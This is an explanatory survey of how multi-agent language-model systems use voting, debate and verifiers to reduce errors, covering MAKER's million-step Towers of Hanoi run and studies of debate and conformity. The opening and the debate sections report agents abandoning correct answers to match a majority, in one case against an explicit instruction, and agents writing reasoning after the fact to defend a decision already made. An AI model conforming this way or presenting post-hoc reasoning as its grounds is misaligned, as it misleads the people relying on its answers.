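One question was how far all the people in Australia would stretch if they joined hands. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B each multiplied the population by an arm span, but four gave an answer about ten times too small. The fifth agent's estimate was the closest, but when the agents could revise, it divided its result by ten to match the majority, even though its prompt included the instruction that consensus wasn't the goal.

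Mixing models worked better for averaging estimates than for voting. The averaged estimates of five similar-sized models from different developers had an average error of 1.45 powers of ten, compared with 1.80 for the best of the five alone. When one model guesses too high and another too low, averaging moves the estimate closer to the truth, whereas a vote can only pick one of the wrong answers.

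Some of the reference values were clearly wrong, including 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the number of a person's ancestors. Leaving out the questions where the models' median estimate differed from the reference value by a factor of more than a thousand reduced the bias share only to 82%.

All the models were small by current standards, and the prompt made most of them far less accurate at maths than normal. The size of the gap between the vote and the best available answer is therefore specific to this setup, but the reason for it applies to any model whose most common answer is wrong.

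### Reading hazard statements

Voting among different models can also protect against a weak one. *More Agents, More Reliable?* found this in part of a working pipeline. The first agent finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, the second takes images of the page, and the third reads the images and lists the official hazard codes. The researchers replaced the third agent with three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and kept each code that at least two of them reported.

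Each model read the pages for nine substances ten times, which makes 270 calls. Three calls failed for technical reasons. An answer was right only if it listed exactly the right codes. The results below combine substances that have one hazard code with those that have several:

| System | Wrong answers | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
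| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the models' separate results | (none counted) | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, as observed | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The estimates assume that 80% of the substances in use have several hazard codes. Both rows for the vote also assume that the vote counter is reliable or nearly so. In the calculated row, the counter fails once in a thousand tasks. With the 5% counter failure rate considered earlier, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model.

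The vote corrected 36 of the 37 wrong answers from individual models. The remaining error occurred when a call to Gemini was lost. The system then kept a code only if both remaining models reported it, and one of them missed a code. The rule for missing votes can matter as much as the vote itself, so a designer should test it separately.

Nine substances are too few to rank the systems with confidence. The ranges show how the estimates depend on the researchers' starting assumptions, and they leave out sampling error. The researchers also calculated them as if ten readings of one page were ten separate tests, although all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three. When they counted substances instead of readings, the range for the vote widened to 4.8% to 40.7% and GPT-5-mini's to 0.4% to 33.5%, so the two largely overlap.

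The same clustering makes it hard to tell whether the models' errors are independent. Gemini and Qwen never failed together, though about three joint failures would be expected if their errors were independent. But Gemini's errors were concentrated in one of the seven substances and Qwen's in three, so there would be a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap if those substances were random.

### From one answer to many steps

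All of these experiments measure how much voting helps when several agents answer the same question and software can compare their answers. The gains don't carry over directly to a chain of steps. By the chain formula, a two-point gain in accuracy at each step, from 97% to 99%, would raise the chance of completing a 20-step chain from 54% to 82%. But if the agents always failed at the same step, voting would not help at that step, even if it helped a lot at the others.

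The experiments also give every agent the correct question. The researchers ran the hazard pipeline on saved copies of the right pages, so the first two agents couldn't make a mistake. In real use, the first agent might open the page for the wrong chemical, and a vote among the three readers wouldn't catch that.

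## A demonstration of voting at every step of a long task

A vote after every step can catch an error before the next agent builds on it. The best-known demonstration is MAKER, a system from Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves, and it got every move right.

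The puzzle is Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks take just over a million.

Apple researchers had already given the puzzle to single models that had to write out every move. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), even reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm for the moves and found the same collapse. The collapse fitted a build-up of small random errors, the kind voting can remove, better than a failure of reasoning.

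### One move per agent

In MAKER, each agent makes a single move. Its prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, which go into the next agent's prompt. Every agent is a call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

Several agents attempt each step, and the system keeps sampling until one answer has three more votes than any other. Two answers match only if they give the same move and the same resulting position.

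Before counting a reply, ordinary code discards it if it is longer than 750 tokens, is in the wrong format, or gives a position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. The length limit is there because the researchers had noticed that a confused model tends to repeat itself at length. In one such reply, the model spent 2,048 tokens on which moves were legal and ran out of space before finishing its answer. About 10% of replies longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones.

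### Voting to a lead of k

Suppose an agent gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer ahead by k and contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j.

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by k, and its probability is p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one, whatever j is. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to one, which gives

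success of one vote = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.9 and a lead of three, the vote is right 99.9% of the time and needs 3.7 samples on average. A fixed panel of five is right 99.1% of the time. The lead rule does better with fewer samples on average because it stops early when agents agree and takes more samples when they don't.

By the chain formula, a task of s steps then succeeds with probability

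success of the task = (1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k))^s

With p = 0.99 and a million steps, a lead of three succeeds about 36% of the time and a lead of four about 99%. Raising the lead by one makes a wrong result at any step about 99 times rarer, so it lets the system handle a task 99 times as long at the same reliability. This is why k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If d is the acceptable chance of any error in the whole task,

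k ≈ ln(s/d) / ln(p/(1 − p))

For a million steps and a 5% chance of failure, rounding k up to a whole number gives:

| One agent's success per step | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues estimated p for several models on random steps and calculated what the full task would cost with each. Small models made errors about as often as more expensive reasoning models, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. For gpt-4.1-mini, a lead of three votes was enough.

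As with a fixed panel, more votes make errors more likely when p is below one half. If an agent gets one step right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by three produces the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four lowers this to 16%. The whole task can't succeed more often than this step does, even if the other 999,999 steps never fail.

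### How many steps to give each agent

Suppose each agent takes m steps in a row before the vote. By the chain formula, its answer is right with probability p^m. Wrong answers can go wrong at different places, so they rarely match each other, and the system has to draw many samples before any answer builds up a lead. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total cost as

cost ≈ c × s × k / (p^(m − 1) × (2p − 1))

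where c is the cost of generating one step once. With p = 0.99 and k held fixed, giving each agent ten steps raises the cost by 9%, giving it 100 multiplies the cost by 2.7, and giving it 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

This argument gives good reason to avoid very long pieces, but little reason to go all the way down to single steps. The formula includes only the cost of the steps an agent writes, but the agent must also reread the rules and the strategy on every call. At 99% accuracy, ten steps per call could easily be cheaper than one. The exponential growth also comes from comparing whole pieces. Much of that cost could be avoided if code accepted the moves up to the first point where the replies disagree and restarted from there.

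*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a different trade-off that doesn't involve voting. An agent becomes less accurate as its context fills up, but passing work to a fresh agent also loses some accuracy. On long enough tasks, single-step pieces beat one long run only if a full context lowers accuracy per step by more than one handoff does. Otherwise, longer pieces may still beat one long run because they need fewer handoffs than single-step pieces. In one of the paper's examples, single-step pieces never beat one long run, but two-step pieces do on every task of 28 steps or more.

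Handoffs in Towers of Hanoi lose almost no information, because the next agent needs only the positions of the disks and the previous move. Most office work can't be described so completely. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) sets out an experiment that divides a tax task among different numbers of agents. It predicts that accuracy may peak somewhere between one agent and the finest possible split.

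### How independent were the errors?

Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. Because errors are so rare, this is weak evidence that they are independent. At one error per thousand steps, the expected number of steps wrong in both runs is 0.01 if errors are independent and about one if their correlation is 0.1. Even with that correlation, the test would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no shared errors. Over a million steps, however, the same correlation would make the first two votes both wrong on about 100 steps, compared with about one if errors were independent.

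The full run was a better test. The researchers let the first two replies at each step run to 2,048 tokens, then counted the steps where both votes were wrong under different discarding rules. If errors were independent, there should have been one or two such steps at most. There were many more when the code accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and stricter discarding reduced the number. Errors therefore clustered on particular steps. Discarding helped mainly by reducing this clustering, since long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much.

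Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In the wrong replies that the paper prints, the agents misread which disk was on top of a peg and illegally moved disk 13 to that peg instead. They wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the code counted the same mistake as two separate answers. Counted together, those votes would have given the right answer a stronger competitor. Extra samples taken after the decision still favoured the right answer.

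The researchers found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest. A random sample of 10,000 steps has only about a 1% chance of including any given step, so a designer can't count on finding the hard ones by testing a sample in advance.

One flawless run also does not show that the next would probably succeed. With no errors in 1,048,575 steps, we can be 95% confident that the error rate after voting is below about three per million steps, but at that rate only about one full run in 20 would succeed.

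### What the puzzle makes easy

Towers of Hanoi nearly meets all five assumptions from von Neumann's theory. Every step has one right answer in a fixed notation, so code can match answers exactly. The same code counts the votes and almost never fails. The steps are so alike that nearly all have the same low error rate, and the errors are close enough to independent after the code discards suspicious replies. The prompt also includes a correct plan: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

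Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that real workflows rarely have step boundaries known in advance and that repeated sampling is brute force. They propose a system that learns where to divide the work, but they tested it on Towers of Hanoi too, in a simulation.

A more basic objection is that a few lines of ordinary code solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure whether a system of language models can carry out a very long plan, not to produce solutions. Another objection is that real tasks can succeed despite a few errors. The team answers that allowing none forces researchers to deal with every kind of error, and that some safety-critical systems can't tolerate any. They present MAKER as a test of execution only, and Cognizant names planning and idea generation as the next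 step.

These replies are reasonable, but they don't show how many useful tasks resemble the puzzle. If each step has one exact answer that follows from a complete description of the current state, a programmer can often automate the task without a language model. The method is probably more useful when a step requires some reading but has a short answer, such as assigning an invoice to one of ten categories.

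In a small trial, Meyerson and colleagues removed the supplied plan. Some agents proposed ways to split up a multiplication problem, and others voted on the proposals and the results. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This shows that agents can at least sometimes find a workable way to split up a problem, though multiplication is another task with exact answers and a well-known method.

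### Failing within 200 steps

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, another puzzle, in which a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones have to swap places by sliding and jumping. As in MAKER, each agent made one move, the prompt supplied the optimal strategy, and the system collected votes until one answer led by three. They didn't use MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious replies.

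| Model | Moves needed | Success with voting | Success with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

The method that had worked for a million steps of one puzzle failed within 200 steps of another. GPT-5.2's success also rose and fell as the puzzle grew, so length can't be the main cause. Pushkin and Abbé sampled each step repeatedly and found almost no errors on most steps, but error rates above one half on a few. On those few, the vote settled on the same wrong answer every time. The puzzle has exact answers and a known plan, and the vote counter was reliable, so the failure came from the steps where agents were usually wrong.

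Most of the errors Pushkin and Abbé examined were copying mistakes. The models wrote the board as a row of letters and tended to drop or add one in a long run of identical letters. The disks in Towers of Hanoi have numbers, which are easier to keep track of. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they haven't tested this. Different models also had trouble with largely different steps, so a mixed panel might get past steps that a single model would get wrong.

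Their own solution accepts the agents' single-step answers if they are unanimous. Otherwise, it asks agents to write out eight moves, starting from the current position or the one before it, and votes on their answers for the current step. Agents often got a hard step right when they reached it partway through a longer sequence. With o4-mini on the 195-move puzzle, this method used about 4.7 times as many tokens as plain voting.

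Lookahead doesn't help when all the agents agree on a wrong answer, because the system then accepts it immediately. On the 323-move puzzle, this happened so often with 17 samples of GPT-5.2 that the researchers used 70 instead.

### Less regular tasks

When agents vote on website actions, it is difficult to tell which proposals match. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports tests in which agents proposed several candidates for each action, such as a click or a search, and the system carried out the most common one. On the WebArena-Lite benchmark, ten candidates per action raised success from 38.8% to 43.2%, and 20 brought no further gain. On Online-Mind2Web, success fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with 20, probably because agents described the same action in different words, which split its votes.

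*The Six Sigma Agent* addresses this problem by grouping similar answers. Its system splits a business task, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into small actions and gives each action to five agents built on models from different companies. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers whose numbers are close, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. This method may also group answers that should stay apart, such as two amounts that differ by one digit. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from it. If not, the system adds four agents at a time, up to a total of 13.

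The paper reports 3.4 wrong actions per million, the manufacturing standard that gives the system its name. Measuring a rate that low would require checking on the order of a million actions. According to an appendix, the figures instead come from the binomial formula, assuming that each agent is wrong on 5% of actions and that errors are independent. For 13 agents, the formula gives about 1.0 wrong actions per million, so 3.4 is the target rather than the calculated rate.

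The system also stops at five agents on about 89% of actions. Under the same assumptions, at least four of the first five agents would be wrong on 30 actions per million. If their wrong answers matched, the system would accept that answer without calling more agents.

The larger problem is the assumption that agents make errors independently. The paper itself gives an error correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. In its formula for correlated errors, all the agents succeed or fail together on a share of actions equal to the correlation. At 0.08, the formula gives about 4,000 wrong actions per million. That would still be 12 times better than a single agent, but more than a thousand times the error rate the paper reports.

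## Experiments on agents that debate

In most of the systems described so far, replicas vote without seeing each other's answers. In multi-agent debate, they first read each other's answers and reasoning, and may revise their own. A single agent with the right argument might then persuade two that share a mistake, instead of being outvoted by them.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

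1. Several copies of a model, often three, answer the question separately.
2. Each copy gets the question again, along with its own response and those of the others. The prompt asks it to treat the other responses as advice and give a revised answer.
3. Step 2 repeats for a set number of rounds.
4. The system returns the most common final answer.

Du and colleagues reported that debate improved reasoning and factual accuracy, and many variants followed. But Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) found in *Should We Be Going MAD?* that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, which takes a vote over separately sampled answers. Three agents that answer once and revise twice write nine responses, so their debate should be compared with a vote over about nine separate answers rather than with a single agent.

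### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers an explanation for these weak results. In its model, each agent holds some points for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of its points. After each round, the agent adds one point to an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself.

Suppose three agents each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. After one round, each holds eight points:

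| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

The new chances, weighted by their probabilities, average 60% again. On average an agent adds 1.8 points to the right answer and 1.2 to the wrong one, the same three-to-two ratio it started with. A particular debate can move towards the right answer or away from it, but the expected belief in that answer stays the same however many rounds there are. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

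The theorem requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, itself included. Copies of one model that all read each other meet this condition, but a weak agent that listens to stronger ones does not. The weak agent will improve on average, while the stronger agents get worse by listening to it. Choi and colleagues define a collective measure of belief that stays level even in this case.

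In this example, debate makes the vote slightly less accurate. The majority is right 64.8% of the time before any debate, 64.2% after one round, and about 63% after many rounds. All three agents have added the same points, so they have become more likely to be wrong together.

### Voting accounts for most of the gain

Choi and colleagues then ran debates among five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. These are the average scores:

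| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 3 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

On average, voting on the agents' first answers scored higher than debate of any length, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. With Qwen, the longer debates scored below a single agent, although the paper's text describes debate as consistently better than one agent.

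Much of Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes from a single benchmark. On 100 arithmetic questions, voting was right 99% of the time and two rounds of debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both scored about 73%. Llama's vote stays about 2.5 points ahead of debate when the arithmetic questions are excluded. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-32B, voting and two rounds of debate scored within half a point of each other. The evidence here that debate is worse than voting is patchy, but there is little sign that it is better.

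The worst results came from a version in which a central agent read all the responses and wrote the new one. With Qwen, this version averaged 65.5% after two rounds, almost seven points below a single agent.

Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debates towards correct answers. When they stopped agents from changing correct answers, Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 83%, but a real system could do this only if it already had the correct answer. Two practical versions nudged agents towards the previous round's majority answer. In two-round debates, these raised the average to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

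### Giving better answers more weight

In the model, agents count answers without judging the reasons for them. This is the assumption most worth challenging, and several papers from 2026 challenge it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, let agents state their confidence and weight each answer by it. They prove that if more confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises during the debate. In the example above, if each right answer adds 1.5 points and each wrong one adds 0.5, one round raises an agent's expected chance of being right from 60% to 68%. If agents were more confident when wrong, the same rule would lower that chance.

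Language models often sound confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained models to state their confidence more accurately and to use other agents' confidence when debating. Averaged over the eight reported test scores, confidence-weighted debate with Qwen2.5-7B reached 74.2%, compared with 72.6% for a vote and 69.1% for ordinary debate. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 70.3%, 68.1% and 66.5%. The vote appears to use the untrained models, so some of the gain over voting may come from the training alone. But accuracy also rose on two benchmarks not used in training. In debates that started from varied answers, agents trained to use confidence beat agents trained only to combine answers by two points for Qwen and about one for Llama.

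The paper also proposes starting debates from more varied answers. The system samples ten answers and begins the debate with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. With Qwen, this raises the chance that at least one of the five is right from 79% to 91%, partly because ten samples are more likely than five to include a right answer. Without any training, debates that began this way scored 73.8%, slightly above the vote.

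However, choosing varied answers can reduce the right answer's share. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are all different, the chosen five contain only two right ones, so its share falls from 70% to 40%. The proof that starting with varied answers helps assumes that debates with more distinct answers succeed at least as often, which is not obvious.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a step in which each agent examines what it has read and gives out extra points on its own judgement. If S is the number of points an agent holds and C the number it adds per round, its expected belief in the right answer changes each round by

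δ / (S + C)

Here δ is how many more points the right answer gets in a round than it would if the agent divided the round's points according to its existing belief. When δ is zero, belief stays level, as in the original theorem. Suppose that each agent in the example gives out one extra point per round and δ is always 0.2. Belief in the right answer then rises by 2.2 percentage points in the first round, 1.5 in the second and 1.2 in the third. The gains shrink because each new point is a smaller share of the agent's total.

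To raise δ, Liu and colleagues trained a model on pairs of its own conflicting solutions to maths problems, rewarding it for reaching the right answer. Before this training, a round of debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B changed average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 54.2% to 53.6%. After it, debate raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.6%, the largest gain from debate among these studies. But on the 2024 AIME, a maths contest, a plain vote over 32 samples from the same trained model scored 43.4%, against 37.9% for debate. The debate used only ten responses per problem, so this isn't an equal comparison either, but it suggests that much of the benefit of the training is available without debate.

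### A right answer among the first proposals

Better weighting helps only if there is something right to weight. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the gain from debate over the first vote into three parts:

gain = H × R + M × I − V × L

- H is the share of questions where the vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer, and R is the fraction of these that debate fixes.
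- M is the share where no agent has the right answer, and I is the fraction where debate finds it anyway.
- V is the share where the vote is already right, and L is the fraction of these that debate spoils.

In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B debated 300 exam questions. The first vote was right on 72.3% of them, and at least one agent was right on 84%, so on 11.7% the vote was wrong even though some agent had the right answer. Fixing 40% of those questions would add 4.7 points, but spoiling just 6.5% of the questions the vote had right would cancel that gain. The questions the first vote gets right are usually by far the largest group, so a debate has to preserve right answers at a much higher rate than it fixes wrong ones.

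Debate raised the vote's accuracy on these questions to 76.3%, but by the fifth round the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly had fallen from 84% to the same 76.3%. The other correct answers had disappeared from the discussion, so no later vote or judge that picks among the agents' answers could have recovered them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to the content of arguments. They held the proposed answers fixed, removed every stated answer from the reasoning, and matched right and wrong arguments for length. Right arguments moved the models further towards the right answer than wrong ones did, for both models and both datasets. This conflicts with the view that agents only count how many others gave each answer. The effect may depend on the model, since under the same procedure, debates among copies of the older Qwen2.5-3B did not improve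 over rounds, while debates among copies of Qwen3-4B did.

With a similar amount of computation, ordinary debate among copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8%, while a vote over 20 samples averaged 71.6%. Most of the difference came from one set of 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and voting scored 30%. Without that set, debate led by less than a percentage point.

If debate helps only on some questions, it makes sense to hold it only on those. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) have a lead agent answer alone and consult others, one at a time, only when the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest doubt. They cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who use a model to show that one clearly right starting answer can spread through a debate. The selective version used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single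 agent and reportedly matched the accuracy of full debate. It can't help when the lead agent is confidently wrong, because the lead agent then consults no one else.

### Who changes whose mind

An agent that revises its answer after a debate may have reconsidered on its own, without being persuaded by another agent. Fortuna and Bertalanič's agents improved a lot when they revised with one teammate, but the experiment didn't test agents that revised alone. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes agents that revise alone for comparison.

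Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On those, each agent answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from the same first answer:

| What the agent saw | Answers changed | Agents right, disputed questions | Vote right, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any revision | | 36.9% | 76.22% |
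| Only its own response | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

Seeing other agents' reasons made individual agents more accurate than reflecting alone, but it did not make the majority vote more accurate. Compared with reflection, it turned 107 wrong majorities into right ones and 107 right majorities into wrong ones. It also used 57% more tokens.

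Agents with the right answer switched to a wrong one 24% of the time when simply asked to reconsider. After seeing their peers' answers, they adopted a peer's wrong answer 26% of the time. The similar rate without peer answers suggests that peer pressure doesn't explain all of the 26%.

To isolate the influence of peers, Hao and colleagues looked at agents that had kept their answer when reflecting alone. After seeing the others' answers, 20% of the agents that were right switched to a wrong answer, while 38% of those that were wrong and had at least one right peer switched to the right answer. Part of this difference arose because the two groups had different numbers of peers who agreed with them. After adjusting for that, the rates were 24% and 33%. Also showing agents their peers' reasons raised the rates to 32% and 40%, so reasons made both kinds of switch more likely by similar amounts.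 Peer influence still favoured right answers on balance, but about half of the wrong agents had no right peer.

Agents were also influenced by how many of their peers gave an answer. In a test with constructed peer answers, accuracy was 6% when none of four peers was right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. This helps explain why individual accuracy rose but the accuracy of the majority vote didn't. When the majority is right, an agent that switches to the majority's answer becomes more accurate, but the result of the vote stays the same.

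GPT-4o is an old model, and models differ widely in how often they change their answers. When reflecting alone on disputed questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models by interrupting agents that were about to change their answers and forcing them to answer before writing any reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B already gave its new answer in 65% of these cases after reading its peers' responses, compared with 22% when it reflected alone. The other two models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. So the reasoning an agent writes during a debate often defends a decision it has already made. In the next round, the other agents read that reasoning as if it were new support for the answer.

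The peers' reasoning influenced agents more than their bare answers did, and its effect on Qwen was about twice as large. Identical text had much more influence when the prompt presented it as the agent's own earlier response. Telling an agent that a peer had a strong track record also influenced it more than telling it that the peer was a professor. This is mildly encouraging for confidence weighting because agents respond to information about reliability, but someone has to supply accurate information.

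### Higher accuracy with fewer independent voters

Debate can make each agent more accurate without making their majority vote more accurate. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is independently right 70% of the time. Their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they debate first, and an agent who disagrees with the other two always switches to their answer, each agent is also right 78.4% of the time. The vote stays at 78.4% because the debate never changes which answer has the majority.

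The debate made the agents' agreement useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Before it, the three agents agreed on 37% of questions, and were right on 93% of those. Afterwards they always agreed and were right 78% of the time. The share of all questions on which they gave the same wrong answer rose from 2.7% to 21.6%. Anyone who skips further checks when the agents agree would now miss every error.

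Real debates show a weaker form of this pattern. Batra and colleagues found that three rounds of debate improved on the first vote by 1.2 points for two models and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. Debate also raised the share of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with agents that reflected alone. When agents began split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

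After twelve rounds of debate, the agents agreed unanimously on 94% to 99% of the questions they had initially disputed, compared with about 36% when they reflected alone. On disputed questions with known answers, the three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, and the agents that reflected alone to 1.70 to 2.10. For three agents, being equivalent to 1.05 independent voters corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.93.

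In Liu and colleagues' model, an agent's criticism of what it reads raises its accuracy, but each round also gives all the agents more similar material to read, so their errors become more correlated. Criticism improves accuracy less with every round while the correlation keeps growing, so adding rounds should at first make a vote after the debate more accurate and then make it less accurate. Liu and colleagues observed this rise and fall on three of their four maths benchmarks.

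A designer who wants both the discussion and the independent votes can keep the answers the agents gave before the discussion. Disagreement among those answers is still a useful warning after the agents have come to agree. The agents have to write these answers anyway, so no extra answers are needed.

Using different models preserves more disagreement. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran two-round debates among three models from different companies, each with a different role, such as an auditor told to resist conformity. On 39% of 1,754 questions, the agents were split two to one at the end. The lone dissenter was right in about a quarter of these splits, so siding with the majority was still better on average, but always doing so lost 10 points of accuracy.

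Recovering those points requires a way to tell which dissenters are right, which more discussion or another model's opinion may not provide. In Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava's *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether solutions to problems were correct, and debating each other lowered their accuracy in every configuration tested. In the study by He and colleagues, a language model read the debates and could overrule the majority. It corrected some of the majority's wrong answers but overturned more right ones.

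## Experiments on agents and tools that check answers

A single agent that disagrees with the others can correct the outcome of a debate only if a verifier can identify when that agent is right. The verifier may be another language model, a set of software tests or a program that checks proofs. These verifiers accept wrong answers at very different rates, and that rate limits how much a system gains from generating more answers.

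### What a verifier's approval is worth

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the generator (the agent that produces the answers) is right 20% of the time, 1,000 answers include 200 right ones and 800 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 190 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, so 83% of accepted answers are right. On harder tasks, where the generator is right 2% of the time, the same verifier accepts 19 right answers and 49 wrong ones out of 1,000, so only 28% of accepted answers are right.

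Many systems respond to a rejection by generating another answer, and keep going until one passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance that this returns a right answer within N attempts:

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the chance that one attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that the verifier accepts it at all. For the harder tasks, a is 1.9% and s is 6.8%:

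| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 14% | 36% | 49% |
| 100 | 28% | 72% | 0.1% |

With more attempts, the system answers more often, but an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first.

A second verifier helps if its errors are independent of the first's. By the rule in *Odds Law*, each check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which is 19 here. The odds rise from 1 to 49 at the start to 19 to 49 after one check and 361 to 49 after two, so an answer that passes both is right 88% of the time. A third check would bring this to 99.3%. Two verifiers also reject more answers than one, so the generator needs about 49 attempts on average to get an answer past both, compared with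 about 15 for one.

If the second verifier has exactly the same blind spots as the first, it accepts the same answers and the figure stays at 28%. Even a small overlap matters. If 1% of wrong answers fool every verifier of this kind, and the rest of each verifier's errors are independent, two verifiers reach 61% instead of 88%, and three reach 63%. A fourth lowers the figure slightly, because it rejects a few more right answers and catches almost no more wrong ones.

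### The limits of resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, were the first to state this limit clearly, and they measured it on code. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of small programming tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one. They used these original tests as the verifier and much larger test sets to check which of the accepted programs worked.

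Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weak models were more likely to be wrong than those written by strong models. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For several of the weaker models, programs that passed were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of resampling could have let those models match GPT-4o.

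The share of accepted programs that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts allowed. This happens because some tasks are harder than others, even though each attempt is a fresh draw. If half the tasks are like the 20% case above and half are like the 2% case, 70% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are right, because most of them come from the easier tasks. If the system resamples until every task has an accepted answer, that share falls to 55%.

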